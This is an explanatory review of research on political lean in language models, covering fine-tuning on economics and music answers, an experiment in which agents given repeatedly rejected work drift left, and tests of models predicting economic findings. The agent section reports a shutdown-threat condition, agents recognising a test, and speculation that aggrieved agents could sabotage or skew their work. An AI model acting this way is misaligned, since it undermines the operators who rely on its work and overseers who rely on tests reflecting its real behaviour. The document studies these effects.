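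Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model must always emphasise some things over others. De Bie would prefer competition between openly different models to government rules on ideology.

Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what causes these differences, because most companies publish too little about how they build their models. The study's title nevertheless suggests that creators cause them. A Russian company might choose more Russian text for pretraining, reward different answers in fine-tuning, or do both. Bladon and Bent compared base and tuned models, and their results suggest that fine-tuning caused one such difference, Qwen's preference for China.

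## Can 200 economics answers change a model's whole outlook?

Fine-tuning a language model on a few economics answers can shift its answers about crime, schools and the environment. Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat reported this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, which they presented at a machine-learning workshop in July 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 200 answers to economics questions, then asked it hundreds of questions on other subjects. If ordinary fine-tuning has similar side effects, a developer could change a model's politics without training it on any political material.

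Researchers already knew that openly partisan text could shift a model's politics. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used a large model to turn right-wing posts from Truth Social and left-wing posts from Reddit into pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then used preference tuning to steer two smaller models to the right or left. In one right-wing example, the preferred answer names Fox News and the Heritage Foundation as trusted sources, so it is unsurprising that such data made a model more conservative. Graham and colleagues instead used material that a company might choose in good faith.

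### Three answers to every question

Claude Opus 4 wrote three answers to each of the 200 questions. One followed left-leaning economists such as Joseph Stiglitz and Thomas Piketty, one followed right-leaning economists such as Milton Friedman, and one gave a balanced textbook account. All three had to read like dry academic economics, with no parties, politicians, partisan slogans or culture-war topics.

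One question was what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer was to favour taxes on consumption, because taxes on capital and profits discourage investment. The left-leaning answer was to favour taxes on capital income and wealth, because these are concentrated among the rich. The balanced answer weighed efficiency, fairness and administrative cost. During training, the model was given only the questions and one set of answers, with no description of the school of thought behind them.

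### How far the change spread

The researchers call the spread of the change its breadth. They tested ten subjects that were absent from the training data, including criminal justice, health, moral questions and history before 1900. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For each question,

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before fine-tuning

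so a negative number means a move to the right. A subject counts towards breadth if its average shift differs significantly from zero.

All ten subjects moved in the expected direction. The average shift was −0.20 after training on the right-leaning answers and +0.20 after training on the left-leaning ones. Criminal justice moved furthest to the right (−0.32) and cultural taste least (−0.13). Preferences about everyday things such as food and shopping mostly moved too. On 46 control questions about hobbies and practical skills, the shifts were only −0.02 and +0.05.

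A model could be a poor judge of answers from related models, so Graham and colleagues had three other models score the same answers. Their scores matched in direction but differed somewhat in size, ranging from +0.15 to +0.24 for the left-trained model. The team also repeated the training with human-written text from the websites of American think tanks. The shifts were smaller, at −0.07 and +0.11, even though this text was openly about policy.

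### More than a prompt can do

A model may change its answers simply because it has examples to imitate. To measure what fine-tuning adds, the researchers gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training questions and answers in its system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective and values on every topic. They call the extra shift from fine-tuning "amplification".

On new economics questions, the examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. They moved the model by −0.21 versus −0.26 on the right-leaning side, and by +0.17 versus +0.24 on the left-leaning side. On other subjects, the right-leaning and left-leaning sides differed greatly.

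| Subject | Right-leaning, fine-tuned | Right-leaning, prompted | Left-leaning, fine-tuned | Left-leaning, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Health | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Education | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Average of all ten subjects | −0.20 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

Five left-leaning examples in the prompt produced about three-quarters of the shift that fine-tuning did, while five right-leaning examples had almost no overall effect. GPT-4.1 already leaned left, which may have made it easier to push further left. The paper recommends prompting as an easy way to predict which direction fine-tuning will move a model, but on criminal justice the right-leaning examples gave the wrong direction.

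The comparison is also uneven, because the prompted model was given five examples, while the fine-tuned one was trained on all 200 four times. Some of the amplification may therefore come from the larger number of examples rather than from fine-tuning itself.

### Why balanced answers moved the model right

Training on the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right in all ten subjects, by 0.05 on average. Its average score went from about 0.58 to about 0.53, still slightly left of the midpoint.

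A comparison with American opinion polls supports this reading. After the balanced training, the model's answers to 1,506 Pew Research Center questions became more similar to those of both Democrats and Republicans. The similarity to Republicans rose more, from 0.662 to 0.690, compared with 0.709 to 0.724 for Democrats.

On some tests, the balanced answers had at least as much effect as the right-leaning ones. GPT-4.1 began at −8.38 on the economic scale of the Political Compass (−10 to 10). It moved to −4.00 after training on the right-leaning answers and to −3.50 after training on the balanced ones. When the team repeated the experiment with Google's smaller Gemma 3, the average shift across subjects was −0.06 for the balanced answers and −0.04 for the right-leaning ones.

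Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications relative to the original model. That could be true, since a textbook answer often starts with efficiency and incentives. But the model may instead have learned to weigh both sides, which would pull any left-leaning model towards the middle. Training a right-leaning model on the same answers would distinguish these possibilities. If that model moved left, it would have learned balance, and if it moved further right, the economics would be the more likely cause.

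"Balanced" also has a narrow meaning here, which is a position between two schools of mainstream economics as Claude understood them. Stiglitz and Friedman disagree about how often markets fail, but neither proposes abolishing markets. A range with a Marxist economist at one end would have had a different middle.

### Extreme answers

Fine-tuning also made GPT-4.1 more likely to give extreme answers to provocative questions. The right-trained model sometimes endorsed racist pseudoscience, and the left-trained one sometimes defended political violence. A judge scored answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme). On 85 questions designed to draw out far-left views, the original model scored 0.11 and the left-trained model 0.37.

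Ideology can't explain all of this, because the right-trained model scored 0.31 on the same far-left questions and the balanced one scored 0.22. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning of almost any kind can weaken a model's safety training, which probably accounts for part of the increase. Weaker safety training does not explain the results on ordinary subjects, where the left-leaning and right-leaning data moved the model in opposite directions.

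### Learning an author instead of an argument

The proposed explanation is that the model infers what kind of author would write such answers and takes on that persona. In pretraining, a model learns which opinions tend to go together. Someone who distrusts regulation in dry academic prose is also more likely to favour strict sentencing, say, or to doubt environmental rules. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for producing the 200 answers. It could learn 200 separate positions, but it could also move towards a single character who would hold them all, and that character's other opinions would come along. This closely resembles Marks and colleagues' account of how fine-tuning shapes the Assistant. (A persona may also come from the work an agent is doing, without any new training.)

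The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment with answers about musical taste. The team fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers expressing a preference for country music, and another on 100 expressing a preference for pop, indie and hip-hop. The answers mentioned no parties, politicians or policies. Training on the country answers moved the model's responses on the ten subjects to the right by an average of 0.22, slightly more than training on the right-leaning economics answers had. Training on the other set moved them to the left by an average of 0.15.

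Training on musical taste also changed the model's economic views. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, the version trained to prefer country music moved from −8.38 to +3.38, further right than any of the economics-trained models for which the team published a score. A preference for Johnny Cash contains no argument about taxes, so the model must have drawn on an association between country music and conservative opinions. Six models from different companies made the same association when they labelled the music answers without being told which side they came from. But the data did contain some social attitudes, such as an answer recommending country classics for children partly because their lyrics "aren't filthy".

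Other music data produced a more mixed persona. After learning to praise classical music the way a snobbish professor would, the model moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment. A certain kind of professor might well hold both views, but a simple left-right switch would not produce that pattern.

Some results fit the persona explanation less well. The researchers asked the economics-trained models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The right-trained models chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" more often than the original model, and the left-trained models chose them less often. Free-market economists aren't known for preferring these directions, so imitating one doesn't obviously explain the result. Graham and colleagues suspect that the cause is a shallow association between words, and similar associations may also contribute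 to the political shifts.

The effect of tone is also unclear. The team rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in a chatbot's friendly style but kept the same arguments. This reduced the average shift in the judge's scores from −0.20 to −0.13, as we might expect if the academic prose had suggested a more distinctive author. But on the Political Compass, the model trained on the friendly answers moved much further right, to +1.38, compared with −4.00 for the model trained on the academic ones.

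In their workshop slides for *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, the researchers write that the models "seem to adopt specific personas", but that "we don't really know the mechanism yet". They suggest looking inside the models for features that could be responsible. If a single feature represented the persona, suppressing it should undo the shifts in all the subjects at once.

Still, the results suggest how fine-tuning could affect a model's economic views even when the fine-tuning data are more slanted than web text on civil rights but not on markets, as with Olmo 3. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on about 50 pieces of workplace advice that emphasised diversity and structural causes of unfairness. Across the ten subjects, the model's answers shifted left by an average of 0.15, nearly as much as after training on the left-leaning economics answers. Socially progressive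 examples might therefore move a model's answers on taxes and unions, but the team published no economic score for this version.

### Why other training spreads so little

Anthropic's experience seems to conflict with these findings. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, so he evidently does not think poor generalisation rules out personas.

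Part of the conflict comes from different standards of success. A shift of 0.20 counts as broad if it appears in many subjects, even if many individual answers hardly change. After training on 200 right-leaning answers, GPT-4.1 was still well to the left on the Political Compass, and its closest match in a German voter guide was still the Greens. A company that wants its model to behave honestly needs it to do so nearly every time, so it would call a change of this kind a failure.

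The test questions also resembled the training questions, since both asked for a short written answer in a chat. Graham and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and did not test reasoning models. Claude also carries out long tasks with software tools, and a trait learned in conversation may never affect how it does them.

The training examples may also matter because of what they reveal about their author. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained older Claude models to behave better in difficult situations. Examples that closely resembled one test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better, and nearly eliminated the model's own misbehaviour on a test that looked different from the training. A correct action can have many motives, so it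 is weak evidence of the character behind it. Advice with reasons is stronger evidence, and all 200 economics answers gave reasons from the same point of view.

The shifts shrank when Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary chatbot answers about programming and everyday tasks. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift (+0.10), and the right-trained model kept almost none (−0.02). Large AI companies use far more examples, from many sources, to turn a base model into a chatbot, so a few hundred slanted answers would probably have less effect. A business that adapts a finished model with a small dataset of its own doesn't have this other data to dilute slanted answers.

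The ordinary answers had no political content, yet they undid the rightward shift much more completely than the leftward one. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4.1's existing left lean. GPT-4.1 had written those answers itself, so they may have restored its usual assistant persona and the political views that came with it.

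## Why do overworked AI agents start to sound like Marxists?

AI agents give slightly more left-wing answers after a manager repeatedly rejects their work without saying why. This is most likely because the situation resembles the bad jobs people complain about in the training text, so the model writes a little more like someone in such a job. However, the experiment that found this change lacked the comparisons needed to rule out other explanations.

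An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, Andrew Hall of Stanford and Jeremy Nguyen of Swinburne Business School in Melbourne published the experiment in early 2026 as *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*. The economics study fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but this experiment gave the models no new training and varied only the conversation.

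The idea came from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. Nguyen told Fortune, in Lichtenberg's *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork* (2026), that a few agents there had written about Marxism and other agents had upvoted them. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) describes a similar exchange on an open agent network, in which one agent complained that humans treat its kind as "a frictionless resource" and another replied with support from the "CAP Union" (Collective of Autonomous Processors). Posts like these are weak evidence because an agent's owner may have told it what to write, whereas the researchers could control the instructions in an experiment.

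### Worker C

The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team. Its job was to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied four things:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| The work | The manager quickly accepts the summary with clear feedback, or rejects adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what is wrong |
| Pay | Equal, unequal because of performance, unequal because of a coin flip, or higher for a system that a human operates |
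| The manager's tone | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| The stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

The team tested all 32 combinations in 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After the task, each agent rated political statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe their AI models. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion articles about their experience.

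"Overwork" is a loose name for the harder version of the job, in which the agent revised one summary several times. The two versions also differed in feedback, because only one group received clear feedback. So the results can't show whether the repetition or the lack of explanation mattered. A third group, with six rounds of revision and a good reason for each, would have separated the two effects.

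### The size of the effect

After the repetitive work, the models expressed less belief in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, so an average answer of 4, the midpoint, would fall to about 3.8. The largest change was on the statement "Society needs radical restructuring", which the models endorsed more strongly than after the easy work.

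The researchers accept that these raw differences are not large, but consider them meaningful because of another measure, Cohen's d. It compares the difference between two groups with how much the individual answers vary:

d = (average after repetitive work − average after easy work) / standard deviation of the answers

Sonnet had the largest effect, with a d of −0.6, which researchers usually call medium to large. If we picked one Sonnet session with repetitive work and one without at random, Sonnet would express less faith in the system in the repetitive session about two times in three, compared with half the time if the work made no difference.

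A small shift on the scale can produce a large d because a model gives similar answers from one session to the next. If Sonnet's average moved by 0.3 points, a d of −0.6 implies a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. In a group of people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same shift would give a d of −0.2. Sonnet's d therefore shows that the effect was large relative to the usual variation in its answers, but not that its politics changed much. Imas, Hall and Nguyen call their estimates conservative because a few rejections are a mild form of bad working conditions. Longer or harsher treatment might have a larger effect, though the effect could level off.

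Only Sonnet's expressed views on other subjects shifted. It became more favourable to redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to agree that AI companies should treat their models fairly. Sonnet started as the least progressive of the three models, so it may have had more room to move left. The team also ran the experiment three times with Sonnet. If it ran the other models only once each, small effects would have been easier to detect in Sonnet.

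Pay and the manager's tone made no big difference, which surprised the researchers. Nguyen told Lichtenberg he had expected agents to drift towards Marxism because they did the work and received none of the reward. Yet even pay that depended on a coin flip hardly mattered. One possible explanation is that pay took up much less of the conversation, since the agents faced rejections throughout the task but learned about pay only once it was over.

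### Notes for later sessions

By default, a model has no memory of earlier sessions, so developers often have agents write what they have learned in a file that they can read in later ones. In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write a short note to a future instance of themselves working in a different setting.

The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro warned the next agent to expect arbitrary rules and advised it to find out whether it could appeal or discuss them. It also wrote "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those with notes from the repetitive work gave more radical answers than those with notes from the easy work.

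*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* goes too far in describing the agents as having chosen to pass on their attitudes, because the researchers had asked for a note about the most important things the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized" during the session. After six unexplained rejections, the agent had little else to write about. Still, an account of a bad job changed political answers even when it contained no political opinions. Musical taste had a similar effect in the fine-tuning experiment.

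### Marxist rebels in the headlines

The researchers wrote the statement that society needs radical restructuring, and the agents only rated how far they agreed with it. Fortune's headline nevertheless described an AI "resentfully telling its masters" this. Blaze Media's *Researchers discover AI bots turn into Marxists* reported that the bots were "tired" and "lean toward communism" under certain conditions. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) blamed mistreatment, although a rude manager and unfair pay had made little difference. Gizmodo reported that finding correctly, under a playful headline about proletarians and their chains.

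The researchers encouraged some of this coverage. They put "Marxist" in their title, wrote of "radicalized" agents and compared the output to class consciousness. Nguyen told Lichtenberg that the effect of the notes could loosely be compared to "intergenerational trauma". The researchers also wrote that they were not claiming the agents were conscious, and warned against sweeping conclusions from one early study.

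None of the six topics in the survey is specifically Marxist. Many people who want to keep capitalism support unions and redistribution, and a libertarian who wants to abolish most of the state could agree that society needs radical restructuring. Subhamoy Maitra, a computer scientist at the Indian Statistical Institute, objected in The Wire that Marxism is a systematic analysis of things like capital accumulation and economic crises, and can't be reduced to complaints about overwork. A survey meant to detect Marxism would need questions about whether workers should own the companies they work for, or whether profit comes from unpaid labour.

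The tweets and articles include the language of labour politics. "Unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that best distinguished texts written after repetitive work from those written after easy work. But a distinctive word can still be rare if it appears in a few texts from one group and almost none from the other.

### Playing an ill-treated worker

The researchers suggest that the agents were, in a sense, "roleplaying". Citing Anthropic's research on personas, they propose that repetitive work led the agents to adopt the personas of people who do that kind of job. People who complain about pointless revisions and an unhelpful boss are also more likely than most to criticise the economic system, and a model that has learned this association could reproduce the criticism along with the complaints.

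This could happen in two ways. The model might switch from writing as a helpful assistant to writing as a fed-up employee, or it might continue as the assistant, but as one that has had a bad day at work. A shift of 0.3 points fits the second description better, since a model imitating someone from an online forum for people who hate their jobs would presumably give much more radical answers. But a few sessions with a complete change of character, among many with none, could produce the same average. The spread of answers across sessions would show which happened.

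Hall traces the association to Reddit. He told Lichtenberg that models learn from a great deal of Reddit text, and that many Reddit users take it for granted that capitalism is terrible. Repetitive work, he said, puts the model "into the context of these Reddit threads". Imas was more cautious and said that nobody could tell whether the language came from Reddit or, for example, from a textbook on the revolutions of 1848. His caution seems right, because in Feng and colleagues' early experiments with extra training text, news articles moved models' economic views more than Reddit posts did.

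Maitra argued in The Wire that a model trained extensively on management literature and free-market economics might instead praise productivity and deregulation. Running the Worker C experiment on models with different training text would test this prediction and show whether the leftward shift depends on the training data. It would also help to try base models, which could continue a transcript of Worker C's day without any fine-tuning as an assistant.

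In a discussion on the forum Tildes, *Overworked AI agents turn Marxist*, one commenter called the result "just prompting", because text close to Marxist language makes more Marxist language likely. That is right about the mechanism, since only the text in the conversation changed. But the result is still interesting because the text contained no political opinions. It did mention workers, a manager and pay, which are already close to labour politics. Both groups were given those words, so the words alone can't explain the difference between the groups, but the effect might disappear without them. Researchers could test this by having software, rather than a manager, return the same summary six times with the message that it does not meet the rubric.

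Agents don't always behave like people in the same job. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested agents that estimated account balances on behalf of human auditors. Earlier research had found that auditors yield to pressure from superiors and clients, and that career and financial incentives move them towards the client's position. The agents differed from human auditors in both respects, which counts against the idea that a workplace setting automatically produces typical human behaviour. But the career incentive in that experiment was for the human auditor, whereas the manager rejected Worker C's own work. The audit agent therefore had less reason to respond as if its own career were at stake.

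### Cues from the survey

The agents may also have tried to give the answers that seemed to be expected. A model that has just been through six arbitrary rejections and must then rate the legitimacy of "the system" could reasonably take this as an invitation to complain. The request for tweets and articles about its experience was an even clearer invitation. Agents in the easy version answered the same questions, so the survey alone can't have caused the difference. But combined with the bad experience, it could have made one kind of answer seem more fitting.

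A simple check would be to add right-wing grievances to the survey, such as statements that government rules stifle initiative or that officials waste people's time. Unexplained rejections under a strict rubric resemble red tape at least as much as they resemble exploitation. If agents also agreed more with the right-wing statements after repetitive work, the work would have made them readier to endorse complaints in general. If they agreed more only with the left-wing complaints, that would strengthen the explanation based on human writing about bad jobs.

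The models may have recognised the whole situation as a test. Imas, Hall and Nguyen found clear evidence of this in some of the agents' writing, and say it may limit how far the results apply to agents in real use. A model that recognises a study of working conditions might give the result it thinks the researchers expect, or it might become more guarded and understate its reaction. A reader who commented on Imas's copy of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* raised both possibilities, and suggested that a model is especially likely to recognise the test when a survey comes straight after something that already looks like an experiment.

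### A fair conclusion from bad treatment?

Some commentators take the agents' words more seriously. flyingpenguin's *Why Stanford Says AI Agents Become Marxist* calls the agent "a witness of unprecedented fidelity" that reports on the conditions of its own use. This is partly right, because an agent whose adequate work has been rejected six times without explanation has good evidence that its manager is arbitrary. Gemini's note about arbitrary rules described the experiment accurately.

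But to conclude from one unfair manager that society needs radical restructuring, an agent would need evidence that such managers are common and that the economic system produces them. The result for pay also counts against the idea that the agents were reasoning from their situation. Pay decided by a coin flip is a plain case of reward without merit, so an agent reasoning this way should have responded to it at least as much as to a pedantic manager.

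A more direct test of this would vary the employer, so that the same rejections came from a manager at a private firm, a state-owned company or a worker-owned cooperative. An agent that reasons from its situation should become more critical of whichever arrangement treated it badly. If it became more critical of capitalism even after bad treatment in a state planning office, it would probably be repeating an association between bad jobs and anti-capitalism.

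### Telling the explanations apart

| Change to the experiment | Result to look for | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads about the same treatment of another worker | The shift becomes much smaller | The agent plays the role of the worker |
| The survey adds right-wing grievances | Agreement with these rises as well | The agent follows cues to complain |
| Researchers compare sessions with and without signs that the agent recognised a test | The shift appears mainly in sessions with such signs | The agent responds to being tested |
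| The agent learns before the survey that a software fault caused the rejections | The shift disappears | The agent draws conclusions from its treatment |

No single comparison would settle the question. If reading about another worker produced the full shift, for example, the agent might be drawing a conclusion from the story or continuing in its vocabulary. The software fault would help separate these explanations, because it removes the reason to blame the manager but leaves the words of the rejections in the conversation. After this correction, the shift should persist if it came from the vocabulary but disappear if it was a reasoned conclusion. Comparing sessions by signs that the agent recognised the test is the weakest of the four checks, since an agent can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

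### From answers to actions

Agents might act on these views, which is the practical worry. Imas, Hall and Nguyen suggest that an agent that considers the system unfair might neglect or sabotage its work, or decide insurance claims and job applications differently. They did not test this. Hall told Lichtenberg that there is "no gap between what these agents say and what they do", but added that the team would test it. His claim is doubtful as a general rule, because models' political answers change so much between a questionnaire and an essay.

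Hall has since paid outside researchers for short projects that include tests of AI agents at work, according to *Claude goes on strike, and other results from our Fall Grants program* (2026). A useful test of the economic question would give agents either the repetitive or the easy job, and then an ordinary task with money at stake, such as deciding compensation claims against an employer where the correct answers are known. An agent that had only picked up the language of a disgruntled worker should decide the claims as accurately as before, while one whose judgement had shifted would start to approve weak claims from employees.

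## Do models judge economic evidence fairly?

Language models predict the results of economic studies less accurately when the results favour markets than when they favour government intervention. The average gap is about ten percentage points. The gap could reflect political bias, but it would also appear if models had learned that published findings favour intervention slightly more often and guessed accordingly. Most models give mainstream answers to questions from surveys of leading economists.

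### Predicting the results of studies

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, from April 2026, Donggyu Lee and six colleagues tested models on findings instead of opinions. They used *EconCausal* (2025), a collection of 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a direction of effect and a description of the setting. The model is given everything except the direction and predicts whether the cause raised the outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects.

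Ideology makes no difference to most of these predictions. Supporters and critics of free markets would both expect a jump in oil prices to raise inflation, but they would probably disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. To find the disputed cases, Lee and colleagues asked four language models what a supporter of intervention and a supporter of markets would each expect, without showing them the study's result. The models' majority answers for the two sides differed on 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. The evidence supported the interventionist prediction in 507 of these cases, the market prediction in 371 and neither in 178.

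The researchers then tested 20 models. When the evidence favoured the interventionist prediction, the models were right 70.3% of the time on average, compared with 59.8% when it favoured the market one. Seventeen of the models had a gap in this direction. The gap remained when the team tried five other versions of the prompt, whereas many questionnaire results change with the wording.

The models did worst on the 178 findings that matched neither side's prediction, a weakness with no obvious political direction. Going by the published averages, they got only about one in six of these right, though Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly half. In many of these cases the study had presumably found no clear effect, a result that models seem to seldom predict. For someone asking about a disputed policy, a false claim that it had a clear effect may be a bigger risk than political bias.

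### Large gaps in health care, almost none in trade

The gap was 20.2 points in health care and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade. Labour and financial regulation fell in between. These differences are uncertain because some fields had few disputed findings, with about 100 on health care and 38 on trade. They also don't match the results for reward models trained on facts, which showed almost no lean on health care.

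The models differed just as much. The table shows the three exceptions and four others for comparison.

| Model | Right when evidence favoured intervention | Right when evidence favoured markets | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 |
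| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 |

The exceptions are among the newest models in the test, and Lee and colleagues found that the gap has tended to shrink in recent releases. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model on both sides. Opus 4.6 instead reached its small market advantage by being more accurate than GPT-5.2 when the evidence favoured markets but less accurate when it favoured intervention. Anthropic's goals for Claude can't be the whole explanation, since its smaller Haiku 4.5 had a larger gap than GPT-5.2.

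Adding a single example to the prompt did not reliably correct the models. When the evidence favoured markets, including a related finding that also favoured markets made the market answer 4.6 points less common on average, although it should have made it more common. However, suitable examples existed for only some of the findings, so the sets of questions asked with and without examples differed slightly.

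### Bias or a learned base rate?

On average, the models predicted interventionist results only slightly more often than such results occurred. Of the 878 findings in the test on which one side was right, 57.7% favoured intervention, compared with 59.5% of the models' predictions that matched one of the two sides.

A gap in accuracy can appear even if a model's guesses roughly follow this base rate. As an illustration, take an invented model that knows half the answers on each side and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 60% of the time. When the evidence favours intervention, the model knows 50% of the answers and guesses another 30% correctly, which gives a score of 80%. When the evidence favours markets, it knows 50% and guesses only 20% correctly, which gives 70%. In general,

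gap = (1 − k) × (2g − 1)

where k is the share of answers the model knows and g is the share of its guesses that favour intervention. With k = 0.5 and g = 0.6, the gap is 0.1, or ten percentage points.

This formula does not include the number of findings on each side, which limits what the researchers' main check can show. They worried that findings in favour of markets might be harder to predict, so they had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of every finding from 1 to 5, then matched 352 findings on each side by field and difficulty. The models still scored 69.0% and 59.5%. If GPT-5-mini can judge difficulty, unequal difficulty is an unlikely explanation. But the check doesn't rule out base-rate guessing, because a model that usually guesses "intervention" will also do so on a balanced set of questions.

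Another possibility is that models find increases easier to predict than decreases. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the direction of the effect as well as the model, field and difficulty. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high when the evidence favoured intervention.

The formula also implies that the gap should shrink as a model learns more answers. Gemini 3 Flash fits this prediction, since it was the most accurate model and had almost no gap. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't fit it, because they were about equally accurate on the disputed findings overall (62.9% and 63.1%), yet GPT-5.2 had a ten-point gap and Sonnet had none. Those two models must differ in how they guess or in which answers they have learned.

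The direction of the errors is a better test. If a model predicts interventionist results exactly as often as they occur, it must make as many wrong guesses for markets as for intervention, leaving aside answers such as "no effect". Across the closed models, errors towards intervention exceeded errors towards markets by only 2.3% of all errors, close to the balance we would expect from base-rate guessing. The excess was 7.3% for the open models and 16.9% for Qwen 3 8B, so base rates can't fully explain those results.

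Fine-tuning seems to have produced most of Qwen's excess of errors towards intervention. In the base models, these errors exceeded the others by 1.9% in Qwen 3 8B and fell short by 2.0% in Qwen 3 14B. After fine-tuning, they exceeded the others by 16.9% in the 8B model and 9.6% in the 14B model. The accuracy gap was already about ten points in both base models and grew to 20.3 and 16.4 points respectively. The base models may have learned roughly how often studies favour intervention, and fine-tuning may then have pushed them past that rate. The comparison covers only two models from one company, but it supports the earlier evidence that fine-tuning strengthens a lean from pretraining.

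### Is a base-rate guess ideological?

Someone who knew only that 58% of disputed findings favour intervention would be right to guess, when unsure, that a finding favours it, whatever their politics. But a model could have learned the same habit from text other than research. Web documents that oppose free-market policies far outnumber those that support them, and a model might predict that studies agree with the majority. The habit would then reflect people's opinions about markets rather than research results.

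Comparing fields could help show which source the models learned from. If they learned the base rate from studies, they should guess "intervention" most often in the fields where studies most often support it. If they learned it from popular opinion, they should also guess "intervention" where economists and the public disagree. The tiny gap on trade suggests that research is the source, since economists are generally more supportive of free trade than the public is. However, this is weak evidence, with only 38 findings.

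The 57.7% figure may not be the true rate either. Economists choose which policies to study, and journal editors choose which results to publish. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this selection could skew the collection even if every study in it is sound. A model that accurately learned the published record would also learn its skew.

We also don't know whether people have the same gap. In *EconCausal*, three economists each answered ten questions on one of the benchmark's tasks. They got 70.0% right, almost the same as the closed models' average of 68.9%. Thirty answers are too few to rank people against models, let alone to detect a ten-point difference between two kinds of finding. If economists answered all 878 questions and were also more accurate on the interventionist side, that would be evidence that the gap comes from the questions rather than from the models.

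The source of this gap makes little difference to users, because a model that has it will be wrong more often when the evidence favours markets.

### Who decided what each side expects?

Language models also decided which findings were ideologically disputed, and this could have created part of the gap. If the labelling models predict that a housing subsidy will reduce homelessness, they may attribute that prediction to supporters of intervention and the opposite one to supporters of markets. The tested models, some of which come from the same families, would tend to make the same prediction as the labelling models. They would be right when the study confirmed it and wrong when the study contradicted it. They would therefore be more accurate on findings labelled as favouring intervention than on those labelled as favouring markets, even without any ideological bias.

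The labelling prompt included an instruction to ignore the study's result, but it also included the paper's title. A model that had memorised the paper could still have had access to the result.

Two economics professors checked 126 of the labels; one accepted about 94% of them and the other about 98%. This makes gross errors unlikely, but the professors saw each label before judging it, and accepting a reasonable label is easier than arriving at the same one independently. A stronger check would be to have economists from both camps write down their own predictions before seeing the models' labels or the results.

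Memory complicates the main test as well, because many of the studies were probably in the models' training text. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) avoids this problem by using results that came out after the models' training data ended. Models read the study plans and forecast 3,068 effects from 39 papers. Their forecasts were substantially better than predicting no effect or predicting the average effect from other papers. Models can therefore do more than remember results or guess a base rate. Comparing the accuracy of such forecasts for results that favoured markets and results that favoured government intervention would test for bias without memory affecting the outcome.

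### The same forecast, different priorities

A model can judge evidence fairly and still recommend left-wing policies, because it may give some outcomes more weight than others. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) measured these weights by supplying the evidence in the prompt. GPT-4o mini played a minister or central banker and rated a policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). The policies were a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, freer trade, a tax reform and a regulatory reform.

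Each prompt included either a higher or a lower forecast for each of seven outcomes, which gave 128 combinations for each of the five policies. The model rated every combination 100 times, giving 64,000 ratings in total. The table shows how much the higher forecast for each outcome changed the rating on average.

| Forecast | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
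| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher growth | +2.9 |

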